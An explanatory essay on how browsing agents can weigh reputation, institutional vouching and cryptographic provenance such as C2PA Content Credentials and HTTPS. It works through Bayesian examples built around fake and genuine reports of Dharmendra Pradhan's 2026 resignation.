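# How browsing agents should weigh institutional vouching against cryptographic provenance

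## What a browsing agent has to decide, and three kinds of trust it can use

A browsing agent is an AI system that searches the web, opens pages, and answers questions or takes actions based on what it finds. It has to decide whom to believe, which has become harder now that anyone can fake a letter, a voice or a video at almost no cost. It can rely on a source's reputation, on institutional vouching, or on cryptographic provenance. Institutional vouching means that an identifiable body, such as a newspaper or a ministry, has published the content under its own name and will answer for errors. Cryptographic provenance is signed data that records where a file came from and how it changed, and that software can check. These signals often disagree, or one of them is missing, so the agent needs a rule for weighing what it has.

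Suppose a user had asked a browsing agent on 27 July 2026 whether India's education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, had resigned. The agent could have found a video in which Pradhan seemed to discuss his resignation and attack the prime minister. It could also have found *India's education minister resigns after countrywide protests* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by BSS, the Bangladeshi state news agency. There were also many reposts, some of which showed a picture of a resignation letter.

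The news report was correct. Pradhan had announced on X on 25 July that his resignation letter was with the prime minister. The video was fake: CyberPeace's fact-check, *AI-Generated Audio Falsely Attributed to Dharmendra Pradhan in Viral Video* (2026), traced the footage to a clip that Pradhan had posted on 18 June about a festival in the state of Odisha, to which somebody had added an AI-generated voice. The letter was also a forgery. ummid.com's *Dharmendra Pradhans's fake resignation letter viral* (2026) described it on 22 July, three days before the real resignation, and it went viral across social media within hours, according to Andhrajyothy's Telugu-language news report on the fake letter (2026). An agent that searched on 23 July would have found the letter and its reposts while the claim that he had resigned was still false. By 27 July the claim was true, but the letter was still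 a forgery.

### What the agent sees of a source

The agent works in a loop. It writes a query, reads the list of results, opens some of the pages, and may search again before writing an answer with citations. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, each search result includes an address, a title, the date of the site's last update, and content. OpenAI documents much the same loop for its models, with separate actions for searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page.

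Search results are weak evidence, and some developers tell their agents so. A prompt reproduced in *ExpSeek* (2026), a paper on web agents, calls links and snippets "hardly reliable references" that can only guide the search.

Opening the page gives the agent more, though less than a person with a browser would get. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* described a fetch step that returns the address, title, extracted text and retrieval time. It handles only text and PDF documents, and it may serve a stored copy instead of the live page. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise documents a fetch step that reads from Amazon's own cache. The age of the copy matters for a question like the one about Pradhan, because a page stored on 24 July would show the minister in office, which was accurate that day.

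Software may also trim the page before the model reads it. Anthropic says recent Claude models can write code that filters search results so that only the parts relevant to the request get through. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) describes a design in which an inner step reads each page in light of the user's goal and passes on extracts and a summary. This saves space, but it could also remove the byline, the dateline or the correction notice, because those bear on whether to believe the page and not on the user's question.

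Browsing agents often can't read file metadata, the information about a photo or video that travels inside the file, at all. An agent with only a text fetcher could not have opened the Pradhan video and would have had to rely on what other pages claimed about it. To check a signature, an agent needs the file itself and a validator, which is software that checks signed provenance and reports whether the signature is valid. An agent that can download files and run its own code could do this, but none of the result fields that Anthropic lists for its fetch step contains a validator's result.

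### Reputation, institutions and signatures

Reputation-based trust means believing a source because of its track record, its popularity, its links or other people's ratings. Trustnet, a system built on this kind of trust, was presented at the *Authentic Web workshop*, a 2025 series run by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. A Trustnet user names people and organisations whose judgement they trust. Those people and organisations assess the credibility of particular web addresses, and when the user later comes across one of the addresses, the software shows an aggregate of the assessments. Counting reposts is a much cruder version of the same idea, and the forged letter would have scored well on it.

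With institution-based trust, the agent relies on an identifiable body that has something to lose. The clearest example in the Pradhan case is Rashtrapati Bhavan's *Press Communique* (2026), a notice of 25 July on the Indian president's official website. It records that the president has accepted the resignation "with immediate effect", cites the relevant article of the constitution, and names the minister who takes over the education portfolio. AFP and BSS also published the news under their own names, but the president's office was announcing its own act, so it had standing, meaning that it was entitled to make this particular claim.

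Developers can also decide in advance which institutions an agent will trust. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to up to 100 web domains, and its sample code for a medical question allows the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

Signature-based trust rests on cryptographic provenance. The main open standard for it, Content Credentials from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed package of statements, called a manifest, to a media file. In a June 2025 blog post, Paquin, a member of the coalition's technical working group, compared the credentials to a clothing label. A camera that supports the standard can embed signed data when it takes a picture, optionally with a secure timestamp or a location. The cameras on newer Pixel phones provide such data, according to the W3C workshop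 report.

### Is it unchanged, who issued it, and is it true?

When people ask whether something is "authentic", they may be asking about its integrity (whether the file is the same as when its issuer released it), its origin (who that issuer was), or its truth (whether its content is accurate). An agent that treats these as one property will misjudge the Pradhan case, where establishing one does not establish the others.

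The forged letter may well have passed from one account to the next unaltered, in which case every copy had perfect integrity relative to what the forger made, but its origin was false. Its central claim, that Pradhan had resigned, went from false to true within the week, though the file itself did not change. The video failed on integrity, and its origin was mixed because it paired pictures of Pradhan with someone else's sound. It attributed to him words he had not said about an event that had really happened. A genuine, unaltered document can also make a false claim. A minister could sign a statement denying any plan to resign, and the denial could be a lie even though every check on the signature succeeded.

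| | Is it unchanged? | Who issued it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation** | No help | No help; the agent must already know who is speaking | Gives odds, based on past record |
| **Institutional vouching** | Yes, if the agent reads it on the institution's own channel | Yes, on the same condition | Gives some assurance, since the body had reason to check and answers for errors |
| **Signature** | Yes, back to the moment of signing | Yes, if the signer's certificate is sound | No help |

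People most often get the last cell in the table wrong, though those who build provenance systems are careful about it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on technology the company helped to create, states that validated provenance data does not prove the content true, and that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. Paquin's list of questions for a file covers where it is from, how it was generated, who generated it, and how it was transformed, but not whether it is true. A valid signature therefore identifies the signer, and the agent has to use reputation or institutional standing to decide how far to trust that signer.

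Reputation has the opposite weakness. It attaches to a name, so it is useful only after the agent has established that the content comes from the holder of that name. Otherwise, a forger can exploit an institution's reputation by copying its letterhead. The Quint's *Image of Dharmendra Pradhan's Letter of Resignation Is Fabricated* shows how fact-checkers dealt with this problem manually. They found no credible outlet reporting a resignation, then compared the letter with a genuine one from the minister and saw that the signature and letterhead did not match.

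### Hashes, signatures, certificates and trust lists

Comparing letterheads by eye is slow, and a better forger would have copied the letterhead correctly. Cryptography replaces the comparison with a mathematical check that a forger should not be able to pass.

The calculation starts with a hash function H, which turns a file m of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash and written H(m). The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel of an image gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that the files are identical. But a hash alone doesn't show where a file came from, since a forger can compute the hash of a forgery as easily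 as anyone else.

A digital signature requires a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically related numbers. The signer creates both, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key. To sign a file, the signer's software combines the file's hash, H(m), with the private key to produce a signature s. Anyone can then check s using the public key and the hash of the file they received. If that file differs from the one the signer signed, the hashes differ and the check fails. Without the private key, it should be infeasible to produce a signature that passes, so a successful check shows that someone who had the private key signed exactly this file.

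This doesn't establish who "someone" is, because a forger can make a key pair in a fraction of a second and call it "Ministry of Education". To address this, an authority can issue a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, organisation or device. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority. The chain ends at an authority that the checking software accepts without further proof because it is on the software's trust list, the list of authorities or signers it accepts.

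So every chain of calculations ends in a human decision about whom to put on a list. In news, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) keeps a list of verified publishers for use with Content Credentials. Participants in the W3C workshops wanted browsers to support such lists, ideally with an indicator like the padlock icon. Young and colleagues call for regular updates to the lists of trusted signers as security incidents come to light. Lists also don't rule out confusion between names. Paquin notes that a forger cannot sign as another party but can sign under a misleading name, much like a misspelt web address.

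### What HTTPS already proves, and how copying loses it

Most of this machinery runs every time someone opens a web page. HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that carries web pages, authenticates the site at the other end, and it works roughly as follows when an agent's fetching software opens the Indian president's website:

1. The server sends a certificate for the domain name presidentofindia.nic.in.
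2. The fetching software checks that the certificate matches the address it asked for, that it is still in date, and that the chain leads to an authority on the software's trust list.
3. The server signs a record of the opening exchange, including random data that the fetching software has just made up. An impostor who had only a copy of the certificate could not do this.
4. Both ends derive secret session keys. Each block of data that follows carries a code computed with those keys, and a block that anyone has altered on the way fails the check.

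A communiqué that arrives like this has an authenticated origin, meaning that it came from whoever controls that domain and nobody changed it in transit. The same is true of an article on a newspaper's own site, so a reader who fetches it there doesn't need it to be signed separately.

A certificate authority usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain, so a lookalike domain can have a valid certificate, and the agent has to know by other means which address belongs to the institution. The language model also doesn't check certificates itself. The fetching software does that, or did it earlier when it stored the copy, and the model receives the address as a line of text that is as reliable as the tool that wrote it. An address in the body of a page is not evidence of where the page came from, because the page's owner can print any address there.

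The larger limit is that the assurance applies only to the connection and ends with it. The server signed only the opening exchange, so the article itself carries no signature. The authentication codes on the data use keys that both ends hold, so a reader who saved the whole session could have forged its contents and can't use it to prove anything to others. Once someone pastes the communiqué into a post on X, the reader's software can confirm only that X's servers sent the post. The reader then has to rely on X for whether the account belongs to the minister.

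Copies on reputable sites have the same problem. HTTPS can show that the AFP dispatch on Pradhan came from the BSS site, but the agent has to trust BSS's claim that AFP wrote it.

Signed files are meant to fill this gap. The signature covers the content and can travel with the file between hosts, so a validator can check it wherever the file ends up. If the minister's office had signed the June festival clip, the version with the new voice could not have passed as the signed original. It would more likely have appeared with no signature. A file can lose its credentials because someone removes them or a format does not support them, as Paquin acknowledges, and makers of deceptive content can leave them out.

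Signing also covers pictures, sound and video much better than writing, which is most of what an agent reads. Young and colleagues note that the C2PA standard works for text only in formats that can hold metadata, such as PDF and Office documents. A paragraph copied from a newspaper's website into a forum post loses the site's HTTPS assurance and has no signature of its own. At least one project in the W3C workshops, the Originator Profile, aims to attach verifiable publisher information to fragments of text within a page, and has so far reached the draft architecture stage.

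## Theory: how far a signature or an institution's word should move belief

Most of what an agent reads is unsigned, so a rule for weighing signatures must also cover unsigned items. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, covers both cases. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

### What a signature does to the odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the rule reads:

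odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if the hypothesis is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio of 50 strengthens it considerably.

Here, an item is genuine if it comes from the source it names. A signature counts as evidence of this only if it is valid and made with that source's key, because forgers can sign with their own keys. Let a be the share of genuine items that reach the agent with such a signature, and f the share of fakes that do. Then a signature multiplies the odds that an item is genuine by a/f, and its absence multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − f).

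Suppose the agent meets 10,000 items and 2,000 of them are genuine, so the prior is 20%. Suppose also that 5% of genuine items (a) and 0.1% of fakes (f) carry a signature. Then 100 genuine items and 8 fakes are signed, so a signature raises the probability that an item is genuine from 20% to 100/108, or about 93%. The unsigned items include 1,900 genuine ones and 7,992 fakes, so a missing signature lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, to about 19%.

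If a is 90% instead, only 200 genuine items are unsigned, alongside the same 7,992 fakes, so the probability that an unsigned item is genuine drops to about 2%. A missing signature should therefore lower belief substantially only when signing is common.

"Common" has to refer to the particular source and the route by which the item arrived, since an average over the whole web could badly mislead the agent. If a newspaper signs 90% of its photographs but a social platform strips the credentials from nine in ten of them, a is 90% on the newspaper's own site and 9% on the platform. An unsigned photograph bearing the newspaper's name is then suspicious in the first place and unremarkable in the second. (How much signing and stripping goes on is an empirical matter, and the evidence from use bears on it.)

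Even at 90%, an agent that discarded everything unsigned would lose 200 genuine items, a tenth of the total. Young and colleagues anticipate this and ask the industry to keep working on display choices and media literacy so that legitimate media without provenance does not lose its credibility.

A signal can be this strong even when only one genuine item in twenty carries it. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* explains why with a model of partly reliable sources. In the model, p is the chance that a source reports a claim if the claim is true, and q is the chance that it reports the claim if the claim is false. A source whose reports don't depend on the facts has p equal to q, a perfect truth-teller has q equal to zero, and a partly reliable source lies in between. Once a report arrives, its strength as evidence depends on the ratio q/p. If q is zero, the report is certain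 to be true however small p is, because the source never reports anything false, even if it often stays silent about what is true.

A signature that appears on 5% of true claims (p) and 0.1% of false ones (q) has a ratio q/p of 0.02. A witness who reports 90% of true events and 9% of false ones has a ratio of 0.1. The witness speaks up far more often, but each report is five times weaker as evidence than the signature.

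The agent's final belief still depends on its prior. With the same a and f, a valid signature raises belief from 50% to 98%, but from 1% to only about 34%. An agent with strong reasons to think an item is fake should keep doubting it after the check succeeds, and should question whether the key can be trusted.

### From origin to truth

All of this concerns who issued the item. The user usually wants to know whether its claim is true, which takes another step:

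P(true) = P(origin) × r + (1 − P(origin)) × b

Here P(origin) is the probability that the named source made the claim, r is the probability that a claim of this kind is true when that source makes it, and b is the probability that the claim is true if the source never made it.

The signed item from the first example has P(origin) = 0.926. With b = 0.1, its claim is true with probability 0.89 if the source is right about such things 95% of the time (r = 0.95), but only 0.47 if the source is right half the time (r = 0.5). The agent should believe the claim in the first case and not in the second, even though the signature is equally good in both. Better cryptography wouldn't help much in the second case, because even if the origin were certain, P(true) would only rise to r, which is 0.5.

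The term b is easy to forget. In the Pradhan case, it rose from a low value to nearly 1 after the president's office announced the resignation, and the agent could then believe the claim whether or not the letter was genuine. An agent that rejects a forged document has not learned that the document's claim is false.

The formula assumes that the signature bears on the truth of the claim only by showing where the claim came from. That assumption fails if, for example, a newsroom signs only what two editors have checked. In that case r is higher for its signed items than for the rest of its output, and the agent should use the higher figure. r can also be lower for signed items, for instance if a camera signs pictures automatically and nobody in the newsroom has looked at them.

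### Where an estimate of r could come from

Philosophers have long argued about how much a listener needs to know about a speaker before believing them. Goldman (2001) sets out the main positions in *Experts*. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept what others present as true, without evidence about the speaker, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley likewise thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us without special information about their reliability. John Hardwig calls a layperson's reliance on an expert blind but thinks it can still yield knowledge.

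Goldman leaves open whether testimony deserves belief by default, but shows how quickly evidence about the speaker overrides any default. Someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes has some reason to believe a person nearby who is describing the passing traffic, but loses that reason on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The default also doesn't help when two sources contradict each other, because it supports both and they can't both be right.

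He lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A browsing agent can look for all five, but their reliability on the web varies considerably.

Arguments are the evidence most open to manipulation. A layperson often cannot assess an expert's premises, so Goldman considers a more indirect way to use arguments. If one debater keeps producing rebuttals that the other never answers, the listener may infer that the first knows more. He calls this a delicate matter, since a well-coached speaker can look better informed than they are. An agent should give polish even less weight, because anyone can now easily generate polished prose.

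A source's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may be because the companies funded better drugs. Still, a source that almost never reports bad news is likely to have a high q for good news, so its good news should change the agent's belief less.

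Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. But a layperson who could grade an expert's past answers would seem not to need the expert. He answers that a question can be hard at one time and easy later. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Laypeople can then check which experts were right.

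Many claims in the news become easy to check later, and an agent could use those to score sources. It would need to record dates, because an account that posted the forged letter on 22 July made a claim that was false then but became true three days later. An agent that ignored the dates would credit the account with breaking the story. The agent should also score each source separately for each type of claim. A ministry may be nearly always right about who holds which office but much less reliable about whether its own policy is working, so a single r for the ministry would be too low for the first type of claim and too high for the second.

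### When agreement counts

Agreement among sources needs separate treatment because the web makes it look plentiful. Goldman asks what a second believer adds to a first. Let X and Y be two sources that both assert H. The likelihood ratio for the pair is:

[P(X asserts H, if H) / P(X asserts H, if not H)] × [P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)]

The first bracket is the weight of X's word alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y repeats everything X says, both terms in the second bracket are 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y repeats 40% of what X says, chosen without regard to whether it is true, because both terms are then 0.4 and the bracket is still 1. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds something only if it is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

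Suppose X's word has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a prior of 20% to 50%. A thousand automatic reposts leave the belief at 50%. Now suppose Y is an editor who makes a phone call to check each story before running it, and so runs 80% of X's true stories and 20% of its false ones. Y's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 too, which raises the belief to 80%. It counts as extra evidence even though Y got the story from X, because Y could have caught a mistake. To weigh the AFP report on the BSS site, the agent would need to know whether BSS checks agency copy or simply runs it.

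Bovens and Hartmann use a stricter notion of independence. Their independent sources learn only by observing the facts they report on, and are not influenced by other sources' reports or the facts behind those reports. In their example of a murder inquiry, one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together, but it deserves little confidence if the witnesses had a chance to confer, or if all of them saw only the jacket and two inferred the rest.

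Agreement among independent sources can quickly raise the probability of a claim. If n equally reliable sources make the same claim, the formula for its probability reduces to h / (h + (1 − h)xⁿ), where h is the prior and x is the probability that a source reports the claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. If sources are only twice as likely to report the claim when it is true as when it is false, x is 0.5. From a prior of 20%, one such source raises the probability to 33%, three to 67%, and five to 89%. If sources are equally likely to report the claim whether or not it is true, x is 1 and adding more of them doesn't change the probability. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) discusses proofs by several philosophers that, under certain probabilistic conditions, coherence among reports cannot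 raise the probability of a claim.

Most real sources are partly independent of one another. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a claim by the product of their separate probabilities of accepting it. A value of 1 means no dependence, and higher values mean more. He proves that if the members of two groups are individually just as likely to accept the claim, and the groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true, then agreement in the less dependent group is better evidence.

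If two groups agree equally often when the claim is true, the more dependent group's extra agreement must come from cases where the claim is false. Suppose two pairs of news outlets cover stories, half of which are true, and each outlet runs 80% of the true stories and 20% of the false ones. In the first pair, the outlets err independently, so both run 4% of the false stories. In the second, they share a bad source, and both run 16% of the false stories. In each pair, both outlets run 64% of the true stories. A story is therefore 94% likely to be true if both outlets in the first pair run it, and 80% likely if both in the second pair do.

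Philosophers dispute parts of this. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If an agent knows nothing about X, the decision of a careful organisation, Y, to rely on X is evidence that X is good. The likelihood ratio can account for this if the agent considers how likely Y would have been to follow X had X been unreliable. So an agent shouldn't dismiss every second-hand report as worthless as soon as it learns where the report came from.

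Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises Dellsén's proof and distinguishes two meanings of independence: deciding for oneself, and having a different perspective. Wright values both because both make errors less likely. The distinction matters for an agent that counts how many newsrooms vouch for a video. Two newsrooms might decide for themselves, without looking at each other's work, but use the same detection software and make the same mistake if it is wrong.

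An agent that can't trace how its sources are connected must still decide whether to treat them as independent. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, absent evidence to the contrary, one may assume each expert's opinion is unaffected by the others' and count them. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share some third influence. His view seems better for the web, where agencies supply many outlets with the same text and a single post can be behind a hundred pages. The choice also matters for security, because an attacker can manufacture apparent agreement, which experiments with planted pages have tested.

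### "The ministry said so" and "it is so"

So far, this section has treated a source's statement as evidence that raises or lowers a probability. Access control poses a related problem, in which a program must decide yes or no based on statements from other machines. Computer scientists have designed languages for this, called authorization logics, which distinguish a statement from the fact that somebody made it.

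*Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002) gives the example of a service that lets a company's employees read a file. The company's personnel office signs a certificate stating that John Smith is an employee. When the service imports the certificate, Binder records only that the signing key "says" he is an employee. Nothing follows from that statement until the service has its own rule, such as "if this key says that someone is an employee, then they are one".

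Suppose the Indian president's office signed its communiqués. In Binder's notation, an agent's policy for questions about ministers might be:

```
resigned(X) :- K says resigned(X), bound(presidents_office, K).
bound(presidents_office, key_17).
```

The first line means that X has resigned if some key K says so and K belongs to the president's office. The second means that key_17 belongs to that office. A valid signature gives only "key_17 says resigned(pradhan)", so the agent, or whoever configured it, has to supply both lines as separate premises.

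The later *Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language*, or DKAL (Gurevich and Neeman, 2007), makes the step from speech to belief more explicit. In DKAL, a party knows x if it knows that p said x and that p is trusted on x. In the paper's example, an online shop sells Alice the right to download an article and tells her that she may download it. She learns only that the shop said so, but she also knows that a publisher owns the copyright and is trusted on who may download the article. When the publisher confirms that the shop is trusted to sell the right, she can conclude that the download is allowed.

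In DKAL, one party trusts another only on specific statements. The shop in the example gives a discount to employees of a certain firm and uses a separate server to check the signatures on their certificates. It trusts that server only on statements of the form "the firm said that Chris is an employee". The shop decides for itself whether to believe the firm, and it can change its discount policy without changing the server. A validator for signed media should have the same limited role.

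DKAL also has two grades of trust, one that the trusted party may pass on to others and one that it may not. An agent needs this distinction when it reads AFP's dispatches on other outlets' sites. It might believe BSS when BSS attributes a report to AFP, without believing everyone BSS quotes.

These logics start from the opposite default to Burge's. In Binder, a statement from outside has no effect until a local rule admits it, whereas Burge would let the listener accept it until a reason for doubt turns up. Burge was describing people, who have to rely on each other's word every day. An agent that reads pages written by anyone, some of them meant to influence it, has more reason to start by treating a statement as something said rather than as a fact. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) applies this distinction to agents that choose between software packages. The registry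 records who published each description, but that identity is lost before the agent reasons about it, and the agent reads a publisher's remark about a rival's package as plain fact. Standing is the publisher's entitlement to make such a remark. The paper draws on an older logic that writes this entitlement as "A controls s", meaning that "A says s" implies s.

The logics do not replace the probabilities. A Binder rule either fires or doesn't, which amounts to setting r to 1 for the claims it covers. That is reasonable when a president's office announces its own act, but much too generous when a newspaper reports on a war. Binder is also monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. This suits access control, because nobody can gain access by hiding a statement from the service, but it suits news badly, because news is frequently corrected. DeTreville notes that certificate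 revocation cannot be expressed within Binder, and sketches three extensions that would allow it: statements that expire after a short time, rules that require fresh statements, and lookups in a shared record of what is still valid.

### Why signatures and institutions need each other

People have to supply the line in the Binder policy that ties key_17 to the president's office, through certificates and trust lists. If the agent is only 50% sure of the link between key and institution, a perfect signature leaves P(origin) at 0.5, and with r = 0.95 and b = 0.1 the claim's probability is 0.53. Long chains also lower P(origin). Three links that the agent trusts at 98% each, failing independently, cap it at about 94%.

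The dependence also runs the other way, since an institution's good record counts only for statements that it really made. The formula for truth shows how closely the two are connected. Rearranged, it is P(true) = b + P(origin) × (r − b), so that the worth of establishing the origin depends on how reliable the source is, and the worth of a reliable source depends on how sure the agent is of the origin. With b = 0.1 again:

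| | Source right half the time (r = 0.5) | Source right 95% of the time (r = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin unchecked, P(origin) = 0.2** | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| **Signature checked, P(origin) = 0.926** | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Starting from the top left, a better source alone adds 0.09 and a signature alone adds 0.29. Together they add 0.71, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. An agent designer would therefore gain much more from both checking signatures and learning which institutions are reliable than from doing either alone.

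The agent trusts a signature because an institution vouches for it, then trusts an institution's word because it is signed. This is usually not circular, though it can look that way, because the two institutions are different and make different claims. A certificate authority makes one narrow claim about a key, which it can check once for thousands of later documents. Louck and colleagues similarly note that their own check on publishers' claims moves trust without removing it. This is worthwhile only if the new object of trust is smaller and easier to audit than the old one.

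A signature always needs something beyond itself to connect the key with a name. An institution's word also needs evidence that the institution spoke, but that evidence need not be a signed file. It can also come from fetching the communiqué from the president's own site over HTTPS, which relies on certificates too, or from calling the press office on a number obtained elsewhere.

A key can also work without a separate name. In Binder, the public key itself names the speaker. An anonymous photographer who signs every picture with the same key could build a track record for that key without any authority vouching for it. This exception covers only reputation. The agent would learn that the key's owner has been right before, but not that the owner is a ministry, which it needs to know for a claim that only the ministry is entitled to make.

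### What happens when attackers adapt

The worked examples treat f and r as fixed, like the error rates of a medical test, but forgers adapt to the checks that agents use. Once agents give weight to signatures, forgers have more reason to get their forgeries signed, and they will steal keys, obtain certificates under false pretences, or find devices that sign whatever they receive. Goldman, citing the legal scholar Scott Brewer, similarly notes that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in courts where each side hires its own witnesses.

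How much damage this does depends on a as well as f. The following figures are for a signed item, starting from the same prior of 20%:

| Share of fakes with a valid signature (f) | 5% of genuine items signed | 90% of genuine items signed |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 93% | 99.6% |
| **1%** | 56% | 96% |
| **5%** | 20% | 82% |

When signing is rare, a modest number of signed fakes is enough to make signatures useless as evidence. At f = 5%, a signature in the middle column provides no evidence that an item is genuine, because fakes carry one as often as genuine items do. With 90% adoption, signatures remain useful at the same rate of abuse. Wide adoption therefore makes signatures more resistant to abuse, as well as making missing signatures informative.

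An average f will also usually overstate the signal's strength, because forgers will save stolen keys for the fakes that matter, such as a false announcement that moves a share price, rather than spread them evenly. An agent handling a large payment should use the f for high-value fakes. Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline camera or recorder adds the provenance, which is a reason for caution with media from those devices. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic, lowering a, or make synthetic media look authentic, raising f. Either change reduces the ratio of a to f.

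The reliability term, r, shifts for similar reasons. If agents come to believe a certain newspaper, people with something to gain will try to place false statements in it through a hacked account, a planted quotation or a paid article. The newspaper's overall record might hardly change while r falls sharply for claims that someone has a motive to plant. If r drops from 0.95 to 0.7 for such a claim, belief in the signed item from the earlier example drops from 0.89 to 0.66, even though its signature is unchanged. A stronger signature scheme would not help, because the newspaper really did publish the item.

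The objection therefore succeeds against any fixed set of numbers. An agent that learned last year that signed items are 93% likely to be genuine can't keep using that figure. The objection is weaker against the method, since Bayes' rule still gives the right answer for the current values of a, f and r. The argument for mutual dependence never relied on particular values, and if anything it gets stronger as they change. When f rises, the agent needs institutions to find the stolen keys and withdraw the certificates, and when forgers copy an institution's style more closely, the agent needs signatures to tell the copies from the originals.

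Using both signals also makes an attacker's job harder, but only if they can fail separately. Suppose half of an institution's genuine items are on its own website when the agent looks, and only 0.1% of fakes get there. Finding an item on the site then has a likelihood ratio of 500. An agent that multiplied this by the signature's 50 would give a signed item on the site a 99.98% probability of being genuine. Now suppose the institution's publishing software automatically signs whatever it posts and nothing else, so that one stolen password yields both the page and the signature. Every signed item is then on the site, whether it is genuine or fake, so the site adds nothing to what the signature already showed, and the correct figure is still 93%.

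## Security analyses: what signed provenance proves and where it breaks

A C2PA signature covers a photograph indirectly, through a short signed record that contains hashes of the photograph and of each statement about it. Researchers have found most weaknesses in what this record leaves out, the rules for who may sign it, and the software that checks it, and few in the cryptography itself.

### How a file gets its credentials

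Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a phone that supports Content Credentials. In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. The camera software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might give the phone model and another the location.
2. It computes a hash of the file and stores that as a further assertion, called a hard binding. The hash has to skip some bytes, because the manifest will sit inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself.
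3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches the signer's certificate, along with any intermediate certificates that link it to an authority.
5. It can also send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that signs the hash together with the current time.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.

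Let F be the part of the file that the hash covers, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the assertions, one of which contains H(F). Then:

```
claim       C = H(A₁), H(A₂), ..., H(Aₙ)
signature   s = Sign(signer's key, C)
timestamp   t = Sign(authority's key, H(s) + time)
```

If someone changes F, its hash stops matching the one in the assertions. If they correct that assertion, its hash stops matching the one in C. If they correct C, the signature fails, and they can't fix it without the signer's key. But these checks leave two gaps that matter. They don't protect bytes outside F, and s doesn't depend on t, although t depends on s.

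C2PA also distinguishes assertions the signer created from those the software gathered while building the claim. An agent should give a gathered caption less weight, since the signer may only be passing it on.

When a picture editor later crops the photograph, compatible software adds a second manifest that refers to the first. Only the newest one, called the active manifest, contains a hash that the agent can check against its file. The older signature still shows that nobody has altered the older record. But the agent usually doesn't have the uncropped file, so it has to trust that the editing software reported the crop correctly.

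C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against complete removal of the manifest, and social platforms often strip manifests from uploads. The standard does allow a "soft binding", a watermark or content fingerprint that software can use to look up a stored copy of a lost manifest.

### What "valid" means to a validator

A validator finds the active manifest, then checks the signature, the timestamp, the certificate's status, the assertions, any earlier files that went into this one, and finally the hash of the content. C2PA defines three results for a manifest, each of which includes the one before:

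| Result | What the validator has established | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-formed** | The manifest follows the rules of the format | Whether anyone has altered it since signing |
| **Valid** | The signature holds, the certificate was in date, and no check has reported it as revoked | Who the signer is, since forgers can make their own certificates |
| **Trusted** | The certificate leads to an authority on the validator's trust list | Whether the assertions are true, and whether someone has stolen the key |

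An agent that looks only for the word "valid" would accept a certificate that a forger created. The strong likelihood ratios in the theory apply only when the manifest is trusted, it comes from the right signer, and the file's content matches the hash.

A trusted result doesn't establish that a file's assertions are true, and C2PA doesn't claim that it does. Its principles limit validation to whether the assertions belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering". In its trust model, the person looking at the file uses the signer's identity and other signals to decide whether the assertions are true. A C2PA white paper on Content Credentials (2025) takes the same position. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review article, adds that verification can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If a manifest listed a crop and a colour correction but omitted a third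 edit, the agent couldn't detect the omission from the signature.

### Who decides which signers count

Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the signers on C2PA's main trust list have been hardware or software, not people or organisations, so the list supplies very little institutional vouching. An agent may learn from a trusted signature that a certain camera app produced a photograph, but not which newspaper employs the photographer.

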